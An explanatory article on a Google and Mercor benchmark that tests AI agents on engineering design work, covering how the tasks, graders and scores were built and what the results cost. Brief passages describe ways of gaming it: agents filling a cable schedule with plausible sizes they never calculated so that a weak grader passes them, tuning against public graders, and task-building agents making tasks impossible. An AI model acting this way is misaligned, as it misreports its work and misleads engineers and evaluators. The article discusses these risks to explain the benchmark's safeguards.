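# Physical-Engineering's Last Exam: Google's open benchmark of engineering design by AI

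## What Google released and what the test asks of an AI

Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, that tests how well AI systems do the design work of professional engineers. Google built it with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and check material for testing AI, and released it in the autumn of 2026. It has 85 tasks in mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering. In each task, the AI system receives a folder of project files and must produce finished engineering documents, such as a cable schedule, a calculation workbook or a 3D model of pipework. The best of the 14 models that Google tested averaged 50.6% of the available credit.

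The paper behind the benchmark has thirteen authors from Google Cloud AI Research and other parts of Google. Engineers from Mercor's pool wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. AI agents built the other 41 from briefs by practising engineers, and Mercor's experts then checked them. Mercor had made similar tests before, and its *APEX Benchmarks* covers investment banking, corporate law, management consulting, accounting, medicine and software.

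The name echoes *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a well-known test made up of hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. PLE has little else in common with it. A PLE task consists almost entirely of reading files, calculating, drawing and writing up, and does not end in a single short answer.

### Why Google built it

Language models now score above 90% on popular tests of knowledge, and companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through many steps using tools to do things like open files and run code, instead of answering once like a plain chatbot. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PLE* that no existing test showed whether an agent could do the paid work of an engineer. They sort the earlier engineering tests into textbook questions, isolated uses of a single tool, and small self-contained design problems. Leading agents already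 score so high on most of these tests that the results no longer show which agent is better.

A textbook problem also leaves out much of the job, because it states the load, the span and the strength of the steel, and the student only has to calculate. In an engineering office, those numbers are spread across different documents, some of them out of date, and somebody has to work out which drawing is current and which rule applies before calculating. PLE tests this work together with the calculation. For the 41 tasks that AI agents helped to build, the paper states as a principle that the agent being tested gets inputs such as geometry, material properties and limits, and must reach an answer it could not have looked up.

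A building code is a set of rules, usually with the force of law, that sets minimum standards for safe construction, such as how much snow a roof must carry or how thick a wire must be. A licensed engineer has permission from a public authority to practise and is answerable for the designs they sign. Han and colleagues aim for a design package that "a licensed reviewer would sign off on". In the scored runs, however, computer programs and a language model check the designs against lists of requirements, and no licensed engineer decides whether to sign them.

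### Inside a task

Each task begins with an instruction and an environment, which consists of a project folder and the tools the agent may use on it. The folder holds 61 files on average and as many as 207. Most are PDFs, spreadsheets and text documents, including e-mails, but many folders also contain design models. Some of these are computer-aided design (CAD) files, which contain exact 2D drawings or 3D shapes. Others are building information models (BIM), which are 3D models in which every object also carries data, such as a pipe's material and pressure rating. The folders also include distractors, such as superseded revisions and sheets from other parts of the project. An agent that takes a motor's power from a superseded equipment list can do every later step correctly and still get the design wrong.

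The agent hands in deliverables, the files that the instruction specifies by type. The 85 tasks require 249 deliverables in total. The tasks that engineers wrote alone mostly require one formal report or workbook. The others require a package of about five files that must agree with one another. For example, a cable must have the same size in the schedule and in the calculation. In these tasks the agent must also list the requirements it applied, each with the clause and the value it took from the project documents. The grader compares that list with its own, so finding the right rule earns credit in itself.

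A model needs a harness to open a folder. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and runs its steps, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Because the harness affects both the score and the cost, Han and colleagues ask anyone who reports a PLE result to name the harness along with the model.

In each run, the agent works for up to six hours inside a container, a sealed software package that behaves the same on any machine. Depending on the task, it may have a mail program, a calendar and a chat application as well as documents and spreadsheets. It has no internet access, so any information it needs from an engineering code or a manufacturer's catalogue must come from the folder or the model's training. It gets no scoring criteria and no feedback during the run. When it stops, a grader outside the container scores the files it produced, and a run that leaves no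 gradable file scores zero.

The test is harder than an engineer's office work in some ways, because the AI cannot call the architect or look up a standard. It is easier in others, because the folder is complete from the start and the client does not change the brief.

Leiphone's *91% ≈ 0%？*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes one task in which the agent must fit the services into a data hall with 128 equipment cabinets, where cable trays, busbars (rigid metal conductors that carry heavy current), chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers all share the space overhead. The agent takes the position of each item from the floor plan, the dimensions from the equipment list and the heights from the section drawings, then builds a 3D model. A program checks the model for clashes (two objects occupying the same space) and for the clearances that the rules require between objects.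 Engineers call this work MEP (mechanical, electrical and plumbing) coordination, and PLE has two such tasks.

Leiphone also points out that a repair in one place can cause a fault elsewhere. If the agent reroutes a cable tray to avoid a pipe, the cable gets longer and loses more voltage, and the design may then fail an electrical check it had already passed.

### The four disciplines

Of the benchmark's tasks, 30 are in mechanical engineering and 27 in electrical engineering, which together make up two thirds of the total. Another 18 are in civil engineering and 10 in structural engineering.

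Mechanical engineers who work on buildings design the heating, cooling, ventilation and pipework. One of PLE's tasks concerns a cooling tower, which gets rid of waste heat by letting part of a stream of warm water evaporate into the outside air. Leiphone uses cooling to explain why design is hard when the choices in a system depend on each other. The diameter of the pipe sets the resistance to flow, the resistance determines how the pump runs, and the resulting flow determines how much heat the system can carry away. An agent that chooses a narrower pipe to save material may need a stronger pump, and the added equipment and electricity costs offset the saving.

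The electrical example is cable sizing, the choice of a conductor for each circuit in a building. A thick cable runs cooler and loses less voltage, but copper is expensive, so the designer looks for the thinnest cable that passes every check. Suppose a 230-volt single-phase circuit carries 40 amperes to a machine 50 metres away. A copper conductor of 10 square millimetres has a resistance of about 1.83 thousandths of an ohm per metre. The current travels 100 metres out and back, so the loss is 40 × 100 × 0.00183, or 7.3 volts, which is 3.2% of the supply. If the project's limit is 3%, the cable fails, although in most installations it would carry 40 amperes without overheating. The next standard size up, 16 square millimetres, reduces the loss to 2%. The arithmetic is easy, but there are many circuits, each with its own conditions, and the same cable may safely carry less current in one kind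 of installation than in another. An agent that copies a single figure from the electrical code without checking the conditions can get a whole cable schedule wrong.

Civil engineering deals with land, water, roads and other works around and between buildings. PLE's example is site design, in which the engineer decides where the building and access road go on a plot, how steep the ground may be, and where rain runs off. Moving earth costs money, so a good layout follows the existing ground as far as the rules on slopes and drainage allow.

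Structural engineers make sure that a building stands up. The example task concerns a roof deck, the layer, often of corrugated steel sheet, that spans from one roof beam to the next. It has to carry snow and maintenance workers, and stay attached when wind pulls the roof upwards. Thicker sheet can span a greater distance but costs more. PLE covers structural engineering least thoroughly. It has only ten structural tasks, so a single success or failure moves the discipline's average by as much as ten points. All ten come from the group that AI agents helped to build, so no engineer wrote any of them from start to finish.

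### What is public and what Google keeps back

The paper went online on 23 October 2026, and a revised version followed on 3 November. Leiphone's article of 5 November describes PLE as a joint release by Google and Mercor. Reports of a competition based on the benchmark appeared on 16 November. By the end of the month, the dataset had a page with a leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and data.

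Anyone can download 29 of the 85 tasks, along with the graders, which score the deliverables, and the container in which the evaluation runs. An outside engineer can therefore read the criteria for these tasks and judge whether they are sensible. The other 56 tasks are private.

Benchmark makers hold tasks back because published ones become less useful as tests. Once a task and its reference solution are on the web, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a model may then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. Developers can also tune an agent to the 29 public tasks by repeatedly running it against the public grader and keeping each change that raises the score, and the resulting agent may be no better at engineering. A hidden set guards against both problems as long as it stays hidden.

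Outsiders have to take the quality of the 56 secret tasks on trust. The paper's scores are averages over all 85 tasks, so a score on the 29 public tasks alone is not directly comparable with them. The public score is also less precise, because one task going from complete failure to full marks shifts the average by 3.4 points, against 1.2 points for the whole set.

The competition is open to agents from outside Google, and entrants can have 13 sponsored models run for free. That is a substantial offer for a university group or a small company. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the best-scoring combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, cost $17.18 per task. At that rate, testing one combination on all 85 tasks costs about $1,460, or nearly $4,400 if every task is run three times, as in the paper.

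Running a benchmark of this kind takes equipment and time as well as money. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, a post on Hugging Face's blog dated 28 November, Rogge (2026) lists the usual requirements as a workstation that can run the containers, a handful of paid accounts with model providers, and a laptop left running for a day. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the grading may need a second container and a language model as judge. Rogge instead ran everything on Hugging Face's own machines. The post reports an evaluation of six open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the code was published with it.

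## How the 85 tasks were made

Every PLE task has four parts: the instruction, the environment, the deliverable specification (the list of files to hand in) and the grader. In the 44 tasks that engineers wrote alone, the grader is a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria. In the other 41, the grader is mainly a computer program and comes with reference deliverables, a worked solution that the agent never sees.

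A task's instruction, files and grader have to agree. Suppose the grader checks for a cable size based on revision C of an equipment list. The folder must then contain revision C, some document must show that it replaced revision B, and the instruction must not direct the agent to revision B. If the person building the task gets any of these wrong, a competent design will be marked as a failure.

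Han and colleagues packaged all the tasks in a format that Mercor had developed for an earlier test, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), which has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues also published Archipelago, software that gives an agent a simulated office, and PLE's containers build on it. The tasks that engineers wrote for PLE follow the APEX pattern fairly closely, but those that AI agents built depart from it and needed more kinds of checking.

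### The tasks engineers wrote alone

Mercor recruited practising civil, electrical and mechanical engineers for the 44 expert-authored tasks. Each engineer wrote a work request, built a project folder around it and then wrote the rubric.

The requests read like office messages. In one, a manager wants to send a cost estimate to a surety broker but won't release it until somebody has checked its second section against the plans. A surety bond is a financial company's guarantee to pay if a builder or developer fails to finish the work. Towns often require one before a developer starts on roads and drains that the town will later own. The bond's size is based on the estimated cost of the work, so a low estimate makes the guarantee too small, while a high one makes the developer pay for unnecessary cover.

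The agent must write a memo for the manager to sign, date it as specified, and save it under a specified file name in the client correspondence folder. The memo must give the corrected subtotal of the second section and the revised bond figure, rounded. It must also include a table of every quantity or unit price that changed, with the drawing sheet that justifies each change.

The estimate is a spreadsheet. The agent checks it line by line against nine sheets of drawings, three of them on drainage, and a hydraulic-grade-line report. The hydraulic grade line is the level to which water in a drain would rise if it could, and engineers calculate it to make sure that a storm will not push water out through the manholes. For example, if a line in the estimate has 240 feet of pipe at $95 a foot but the drawing shows 265 feet, the cost of that line rises from $22,800 to $25,175, and the subtotal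 rises by the same $2,375. The request also includes pricing rules, which the agent applies where a unit price has to change.

The correct subtotal is $1,303,717.70. In the rubric, the criterion for that exact figure has a weight of 10, while criteria for presentation have a weight of 1. An agent that misses a single changed line gets no credit for the subtotal criterion, however close its total, but it can still earn credit for other parts of the memo. A language model reads the memo and decides whether it meets each criterion.

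The 44 tasks have 941 criteria, or 21.4 per task. Vidgen and colleagues used about four per task, but only 58 of their 480 tasks end in a file. Most end in a short message, which has less to check than an engineering memo.

Other requests in this group involve routine project work. An engineer may have to answer a reviewing authority's comments on the plans, or decide whether a contractor's proposed product meets the specification. Some tasks are to determine whether an electrical system has enough capacity or is ready for power. Others involve foundations, the thickness of a tank's steel shell, or the letter that closes out a job. In many of these, the agent reviews or decides something about an existing design instead of creating a new one.

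The engineers invented the project folders from scratch, so they contain no client's confidential documents. Each folder has between 50 and 112 files, including drawing sets, calculation reports, motor schedules, test reports, meeting minutes and e-mail threads, organized like a real office's directories. The 44 tasks share 12 of these folders. Sharing folders saves the engineers a good deal of work, but it also makes the tasks less varied than 44 separate projects would be, because an agent that misunderstands how one project numbers its revisions may lose marks in several tasks.

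Vidgen and colleagues built their shared projects by having teams of professionals carry them out over five to ten days. Team members took roles such as partner or analyst, and one played the customer. They produced e-mails and drafts as they worked, and the experts wrote the tasks afterwards. PLE's engineers instead built each folder around one or a few tasks. A folder that comes from carrying out a project probably contains more material that nobody planned as evidence for anything, and engineers who join a job halfway through usually find such material.

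The APEX team also had experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks work through 96 of them from scratch. The team found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or other task data in 10% of these, and applied the corrections to the rest of the set. Han and colleagues say that each expert-authored task passed Mercor's quality control, but they report no comparable trial by engineers. PLE therefore has no human score to compare with the best AI system's 50.6%, and no measurement of how long an engineer needs for a task.

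### From a six-field brief to a finished task

Each expert-authored task takes a lot of an engineer's time, and doubling the number of tasks doubles the time needed. Han and colleagues therefore had AI agents build the other 41 tasks.

A practising engineer first writes the brief for such a task in a web form with six fields:

- **Situation:** the background of the project and the role that the agent takes in it.
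- **Inputs:** the files an engineer would expect to find at the start, such as a 3D model, an equipment schedule or weather data.
- **Goal:** a quantity to improve, such as the cost of materials or the length of a route.
- **Constraints:** the building codes, physical limits and safety limits that apply, and which pieces of equipment fit together.
- **Verification:** how a program, a simulator or a rubric could check the result.
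- **Expected output:** the exact file formats of the deliverables.

The goal and verification fields require the engineer to define, before any AI agent starts work, a design problem in which one acceptable answer can be better than another and a program can check which is better. The surety-bond memo would not fit this form because its subtotal is either right or wrong.

The equipment hall with 128 cabinets, from the opening description of PLE, is an example of these tasks. The agent gets eight files. One is a 3D model of the hall with all the equipment on the floor and nothing overhead. The others are supporting documents, and the agent has to resolve conflicts between them before it adds the four overhead systems. Every row of cabinets and every cooling unit needs its supply, and nothing may run into a column, a cabinet, a sprinkler head or the containment (the panels that keep hot and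 cold air apart). The routes should also be as short as practical.

The task is difficult because space is limited. Suppose there are 1,200 millimetres between the top of the containment and the beams. A cable tray takes 150 millimetres, plus 300 above it so that electricians can lay cables. A busway (busbars in a metal housing) takes 200, and an insulated water pipe takes 250. A sprinkler needs perhaps 450 clear below it for its spray to spread. These add up to 1,350 millimetres, so the four systems cannot all be stacked. The agent has to put some of them side by side, where they obstruct each other's branches down to the cabinets, and giving the water pipe the shortest route may force the busway to take a longer one.

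An agent called the Task Creator turns the brief into a task. It runs on Claude Opus 5, a model from Google's competitor Anthropic, in the Claude Code harness. It first works out which kinds of document an engineer would consult at each step of the job, and looks for a public example of the deliverable in the format the industry uses. Then it collects real documents in their original file formats. Han and colleagues require it to confirm each document's licence on the publisher's page, and it leaves out any source whose licence it cannot confirm.

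The licence check keeps the benchmark legal to publish, but it also affects what the tasks are about. Many standards that engineers use every day are copyrighted and sold by the bodies that write them. The US government's own design criteria are mostly free to copy, so the folders of the co-authored tasks probably contain more government documents and fewer commercial codes than a private firm's would. The Creator may also generate files when a task needs them.

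Han and colleagues accept an environment only if it has at least three file formats, a realistic directory tree, and distractors. The information must also be spread across documents, so that the agent has to compare them. The Creator names the governing documents in the instruction but leaves the agent to find the clauses that apply.

Besides the principle that an agent must not be able to look the answer up, the Creator follows three ground rules. It has to base every task on real material, such as federal criteria, public drawing sets, vendors' data or site surveys. Every deliverable has to be checkable by a simulator or by objective criteria. The difficulty must come from the complexity of the material, never from vague instructions or hidden traps in the grading. The compulsory distractors can conflict with this last rule, because a superseded drawing is a trap rather than a fair test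 unless something in the folder, such as a revision table or an e-mail, shows that a newer one exists.

The Creator also writes the grader and a reference solution. It aims for about 20 constraints per task, each from a different source or about a different physical or legal concern, but the finished tasks average 29.9. The constraints include building-code limits, agreement between documents, what a buyer can obtain, and file format. The Creator marks a constraint as hard if safety or feasibility depends on it, and soft if it concerns documentation or convention. A design that breaks a hard constraint normally earns no credit for being cheap. Each constraint links to the passage in the source documents it comes from.

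### How a second agent sets the difficulty

A new task then goes to the Task Solver, a second agent that attempts it. The Solver also runs on Claude Opus 5, but in a different harness, Hermes Agent. It usually makes three separate attempts in sealed containers without internet access, and it cannot see the grader or the reference solution. A co-authored task can enter the benchmark only if this one model's average score over the attempts is below a limit, which Han and colleagues do not give.

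If the Solver scores too high, the Creator reads the logs of its attempts, including the files it opened and the shortcuts it found, to work out what made the task easy. The Creator may then give the agent a harder objective to minimise or add constraints to the grader. If the folder contains too little material, the Creator searches for more documents. The Solver then attempts the revised task.

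The attempts also test the grader. As Leiphone points out, a program that checks only a few easily extracted values can pass an incomplete deliverable that looks compliant. For example, an agent might fill in a cable schedule with plausible sizes without calculating them. When a log shows that the Solver got credit this way, the Creator can fix the grader before anyone uses the task to compare models.

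Several people who worked on PLE had already tried a loop of this kind on a simpler problem. In *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote questions meant to take three to seven Wikipedia searches to answer. A second agent tried each question four times, and the first used the records of those attempts to write a better version. On the first try, only 18% of the questions were both correct and hard enough, often because the first agent had planned two searches for facts that the second found in one. After three rounds of feedback, 50% were.

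Most of the gain did not depend on the feedback, which weakens the support for the method. When Xu and colleagues had the agent replace each failed question with a new one, also up to three times, 47% passed. Feedback helped somewhat more on the questions that needed the most searches, and PLE's tasks are far longer than any of those. An engineering folder also takes much more work to build than a Wikipedia question, so repairing one makes more sense than starting again. Still, the experiment mainly shows that an AI agent's first draft is usually too easy or wrong, and that somebody or something has to attempt the task to find out.

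Another difference is that Xu and colleagues dropped every question that the second agent failed in all four attempts, so each answer they kept had been reached independently at least once. Han and colleagues describe an upper limit for the Solver's score but no lower one. They could hardly use the stricter rule because they wanted tasks beyond the reach of current models, but a task that the Solver fails completely might be either very hard or broken.

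In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Meta, where they had an AI agent build whole benchmarks by itself. They note that a flawed grader, an impossible requirement or an invented source lowers the solver's score just as real difficulty does. An agent that only has to make the solver fail can therefore make the task impossible. To address this, they had a language model judge each benchmark's validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and give an overall verdict.

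The judge found faults that no score would have revealed. In one benchmark, files meant to contain only neutral evidence also included notes with the answers. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved the home page of a school of public health instead. A similar mistake in an engineering task would be serious because the grader might enforce a clause that no document in the folder contains.

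### The audit and the final review

PLE has two safeguards against such faults. The first is an independent audit of the ground truth, meaning the values and reference solution that the grader treats as correct. Han and colleagues mention this audit several times but say only that programs and independent agents check the Creator's work at every stage. Li and colleagues describe a similar step in more detail. They ran the agent's reference solution through the agent's own grader and sent the benchmark back for repair if the solution scored below 0.9 out of 1. This catches a grader that rejects good work, but it misses cases where the grader and the reference solution share the same misreading of a code.

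Every co-authored task went to Mercor, where an expert engineer read the instruction, the project files, the grader and the reference deliverables, and confirmed that they were realistic and consistent with each other. If the expert saw a way to make the task harder, they added criteria and changed the other parts to match. Han and colleagues call this step difficulty intensification. They do not report how many tasks the experts rejected, how many they corrected, or whether the Solver tried the tasks again after the changes.

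Much depends on this review, because the expert is the only human who sees the whole task. The expert has to check around 30 constraints against a folder of, on average, 59 files. Even a careful reader could miss an error in a constraint that looks reasonable and has a proper reference. The expert has one advantage over a reader of the surety-bond rubric, because each constraint comes with a source to look up.

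The experiments by Li and colleagues also give some reason to think that the engineer's initial brief was useful. In one run, their agent chose its own subject, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, too high for the benchmark to tell strong models apart. They then gave the agent a subject: judging whether a reply to a reviewer settles the reviewer's objection. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when the agent had been given one sentence of direction, and 65.9 when it had been given a detailed specification and a list of sources picked by a person. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the same change lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

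These are single runs on benchmarks of only ten tasks each, and the effect clearly varies with the subject. PLE's form falls between the two levels of direction. It is much more detailed than one sentence and specifies how a program should judge the result, but the engineer describes the input files only in general terms, and the Creator finds the sources.

### The two groups side by side

The figures that Han and colleagues give for the two groups show how different the tasks are.

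| | Expert-authored | Co-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 44 | 41 |
| Separate environments | 12 | 41 |
| Files per task, average | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| Files in the largest folder | 112 | 207 |
| Size of the folder, average | 3.0 MB | 38.1 MB |
| PDFs, share of files | 51.6% | 31.2% |
| Spreadsheets and data | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Text, Word documents and e-mail | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| CAD and BIM models | under 1% | 12.9% |
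| Deliverables per task | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Criteria or constraints per task | 21.4 | 29.9 |
| Average pay to engineers per task | $4,663 | $3,157 |

Expert-authored and co-authored folders contain nearly the same number of files on average, but the expert-authored ones consist almost entirely of documents and spreadsheets. In co-authored folders, about one file in eight is a CAD or BIM model, and there are also schematics, images, web pages and some code. The mix of file types explains most of the difference in size. It also puts an agent that handles text well but cannot work with geometry at a greater disadvantage in the co-authored tasks.

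The number of files is a poor guide to how hard a task is. The equipment hall task has only eight, far below the average for its group, yet the agent must fit four systems into one ceiling. The benchmark's total of 5,170 files counts each file in a shared folder once for every task that uses the folder. If the 12 shared folders are of about average size, there are roughly 3,200 different files.

Both groups contain distractors, though Han and colleagues do not say how many. In the expert-authored folders, an engineer decided which old versions a project like this would still contain. The co-authored folders include distractors partly because the environment would not have passed without them.

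The deliverables differ even more than the inputs. The paper's percentages imply that the 44 expert-authored tasks require 49 files: 38 formal reports, six workbooks and five CAD models. The 41 co-authored tasks require 200: 125 schedules, workbooks or data files, 42 design descriptions or specifications, 26 drawings or 3D models, and a few scripts and plotted sheets.

A PLE score combines two fairly different kinds of work. The expert-authored half is closer to a project engineer's everyday work of reviews, letters and decisions that depend on a close reading of the file. Design itself features more in the co-authored half, where a cheaper solution can score higher than one that merely complies.

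Engineers received an average of $4,663 for writing an expert-authored task and $3,157 for validating and intensifying a co-authored one. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, those fees would cover about 31 and 21 hours of work. Having AI agents build the co-authored tasks cut the fee by only about a third, and most of the remaining fee paid for a qualified person to check the result. The fees total around $335,000 for the 85 tasks. Han and colleagues give no separate figures for paying the engineers who wrote the briefs or for the computing used by the Creator and the Solver, so the actual saving on a co-authored task may be smaller.

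## The comparison of 14 models and later runs by others

Han and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic, three from Google, and one each from OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Meta. Twelve of the 14 ran in seven different harnesses: Google's Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and four from smaller groups (Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and Pi). GPT-6 Astra ran only in Codex, and Grok 4.7 only in Grok Build, xAI's own harness. Each of the 86 combinations of model and harness attempted all 85 tasks three times, for a total of 21,930 runs.

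Running most of the models in every harness helps separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. If each company's model had run only in that company's harness, a high score could have been due to either the model or the harness.

A relay server connected each container to the model. It was the only address the container could reach during a run, which enforced the ban on internet access. The relay also kept the model at its highest reasoning setting, at which it reasons the most before acting. Qwen3 Coder 480B and Llama 4 Maverick have no such setting. Each company defines its own highest setting, so the models did not use equal amounts of computing on a task.

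If a run failed for a reason outside the agent, such as an error at the model's provider before the first reply, Han and colleagues did not count it and ran the task again. If the harness crashed partway through, they counted the failure and did not repeat the task.

### Scores

The table gives each model's average score over all 85 tasks in its best and worst harness. A score is an average of partial credit, so 50.6% does not mean that half of the designs were usable.

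| Model | Best harness | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 50.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex (only one tested) | 48.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Antigravity | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Code | 43.2% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Antigravity | 42.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 34.9% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build (only one tested) | 32.0% | – |
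| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | Codex | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hermes | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Hermes | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenCode | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | Claude Code, Hermes | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | OpenHands, Pi | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Five models score above 40%, and the sixth is almost eight points behind the fifth. The four lowest-scoring models are all open-weight models from 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about the open-weight models available in late 2026.

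PLE spreads the models out more than APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work, does. Mercor's leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5% and Claude Opus 5 fifth with 65.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small and cheap model, is just ahead of Opus 5 with 67.8%. On PLE, the next version, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is more than 14 points behind Opus 5. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two tests use different harnesses and scoring. Still, a model's rank in office work evidently does not reliably predict its rank in engineering.

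Claude Opus 5 may rank somewhat lower on PLE than it should. The Task Solver ran on Opus 5, so the co-authored tasks are ones that it had already done badly on. Tasks were not selected this way against other models, although models closely related to Opus 5 probably tend to do badly on the same tasks. Opus 5 is only 0.6 points behind Gemini 4 Argon, so a small effect of this kind would reverse their order.

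Results also vary widely from task to task, which the averages don't show. For Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the median task score is 43.5%, well below the mean. It scored under 50% on 48 of the 85 tasks, above 90% on seven, and zero in every run on two. Even when Han and colleagues took the best result from the seven harnesses for each task, Opus 5.5 scored below 50% on 35 tasks. That method still overstates its performance, because the best of seven results, chosen after the fact, reflects luck as well as good software.

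### What the runs cost

Han and colleagues calculated costs from the model providers' list prices. The best combination, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, cost $17.18 per task. GPT-6 Astra in Codex cost $9.15, Gemini 4 Argon in Claude Code $8.21, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code $2.55. The median over all 86 combinations was $6.63.

The price of each additional point rises steeply at the top. Going from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon adds 15 points for an extra $5.66 a task, and going from there to GPT-6 Astra adds 5.1 points for only 94 cents more. The last step, to Opus 5.5, adds 2.3 points for another $8.03. A firm that wanted first drafts for an engineer to correct might well decide that the last step is not worth the money, but it would also have to count the time the engineer spends finding the cheaper model's extra errors, which is likely to cost far more than $8.

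Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. The eight most expensive combinations, all Claude models running in Antigravity, Claude Code or Codex, cost between $27 and $54 per task, and all scored lower than Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The open-weight models with the best scores for their price cost under 20 cents per task, but none reached 7%.

The harness greatly affects the cost even where it hardly changes the score. Opus 5.5 cost $35.15 per task in Codex, twice as much as in Claude Code, and scored 49.3%. It cost $14.82 in OpenHands and scored 49.9%, while in OpenCode it cost $12.53 and scored 47.4%. This may be partly because the harness decides how much of the earlier conversation to send back to the model at each step, and the provider charges for that text every time.

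An average run of Opus 5.5 in Claude Code took 63 minutes, used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $17.18, or about 64 cents per million tokens. At that price, most of the tokens were probably text the model had already seen, since providers charge much less for repeated input than for new output.

A run on a co-authored task lasted 97 minutes and used 39.3 million tokens, compared with 31 minutes and 15.6 million tokens for an expert-authored task.

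### Results by discipline

Han and colleagues give results by discipline only for Opus 5.5. The table shows its score in Claude Code and the range over all seven harnesses.

| Discipline | Tasks | Score in Claude Code | Range over seven harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 18 | 69.9% | 60.7–69.9% |
| Electrical | 27 | 50.7% | 46.7–53.1% |
| Structural | 10 | 46.6% | 40.8–46.6% |
| Mechanical | 30 | 40.5% | 36.6–41.4% |

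Civil engineering scores highest and mechanical engineering lowest in every harness. The 29-point gap between them in Claude Code is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of so few tasks. This does not mean that civil engineering in general is easier for AI, because a discipline's score also depends on its mix of reviews of existing documents and designs from scratch. Opus 5.5 did better on the expert-authored tasks, where reviews are common.

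Han and colleagues name structural and mechanical engineering as the hardest fields in the benchmark. But all ten structural tasks are co-authored, so they are best compared with the other co-authored tasks. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.0% on all the co-authored tasks and about 48.5% on the 31 that aren't structural. It therefore scored less than two points lower on the structural tasks than on the other 31, too small a difference to be meaningful with ten tasks.

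The gap between the two groups of tasks also varies with the harness. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored 53.1% on the expert-authored tasks and 48.0% on the co-authored ones. In Hermes, it scored 49.2% and 48.0%, a gap of only 1.2 points. Claude Code's overall lead comes entirely from the expert-authored tasks, since OpenHands scored higher on the co-authored ones, at 49.1%.

### The figures of 50.6% and 48.3%

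Two scores for the best result have circulated since the release. The paper gives 50.6%, the average for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code over all 85 tasks. Leiphone reports 48.3% for the same model and harness on the 56 private tasks alone.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 48.3% in Codex over all 85 tasks. The two figures are for different models on different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the models tied. Han and colleagues give no separate average for the private tasks, so Leiphone's article is the only source for its figure, and it may have used a number from the wrong model.

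If the article is right and both figures come from the same runs, the average score on the 29 public tasks was about 55%. The total over all 85 tasks is 85 × 50.6, or 4,301 points. The 56 private tasks contribute 56 × 48.3, or about 2,705, which leaves about 1,596 for the public tasks.

This model would then score almost seven points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. Han and colleagues do not say how they chose which tasks to publish. The difference could easily be due to chance, because scores vary so much between tasks that random groups of 29 and 56 tasks would often differ by seven points.

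For an agent tested on the public tasks, 55% is the better comparison. A team that scores 53% on them might believe it has beaten the best result in the paper, although Opus 5.5 probably did better on the same 29 tasks.

### How much depends on the harness

Han and colleagues conclude that the model affects the score far more than the harness does. The 14 models' best scores range from 0.7% to 50.6%. A single model's scores with its best and worst harnesses differ by 0.7 to 12.1 points, with a median of 3.0.

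The comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the range over models includes some that can barely do the tasks. Among the five models above 40%, best scores differ by only eight points, and at that level the harness can matter as much as the model. Opus 5 scored 41.9% in OpenHands, almost 11 points more than Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini 4 Argon was ahead by 2.4 points in Claude Code.

The choice of harness made a large difference for only two models, each of which scored unusually low in one harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 31.1% in OpenHands and between 38.4% and 43.2% in the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 17.8% in Hermes and at least 26.0% in the other six. Both drops occurred when a Google model ran in a harness Google did not make, which suggests a compatibility problem, but Han and colleagues do not explain either drop. Models do not generally need their own company's harness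 to do well. Gemini 4 Argon scored higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Google's Antigravity, and both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored highest in Antigravity.

Pi is informative because it is so simple. The other harnesses give the model a ready-made connection to the mail program, the calendar and the document applications, but in Pi the model has to operate them by typing commands. Opus 5.5 scored 47.3% in Pi, the lowest of its seven results but only 3.3 points below the highest. Part of that difference comes from runs that scored zero. Pi had 16 of these in 255 runs, compared with 11 in Claude Code and six in OpenHands. The ten additional zeros compared with OpenHands lower the score by about two points if each run would otherwise have earned an average score.

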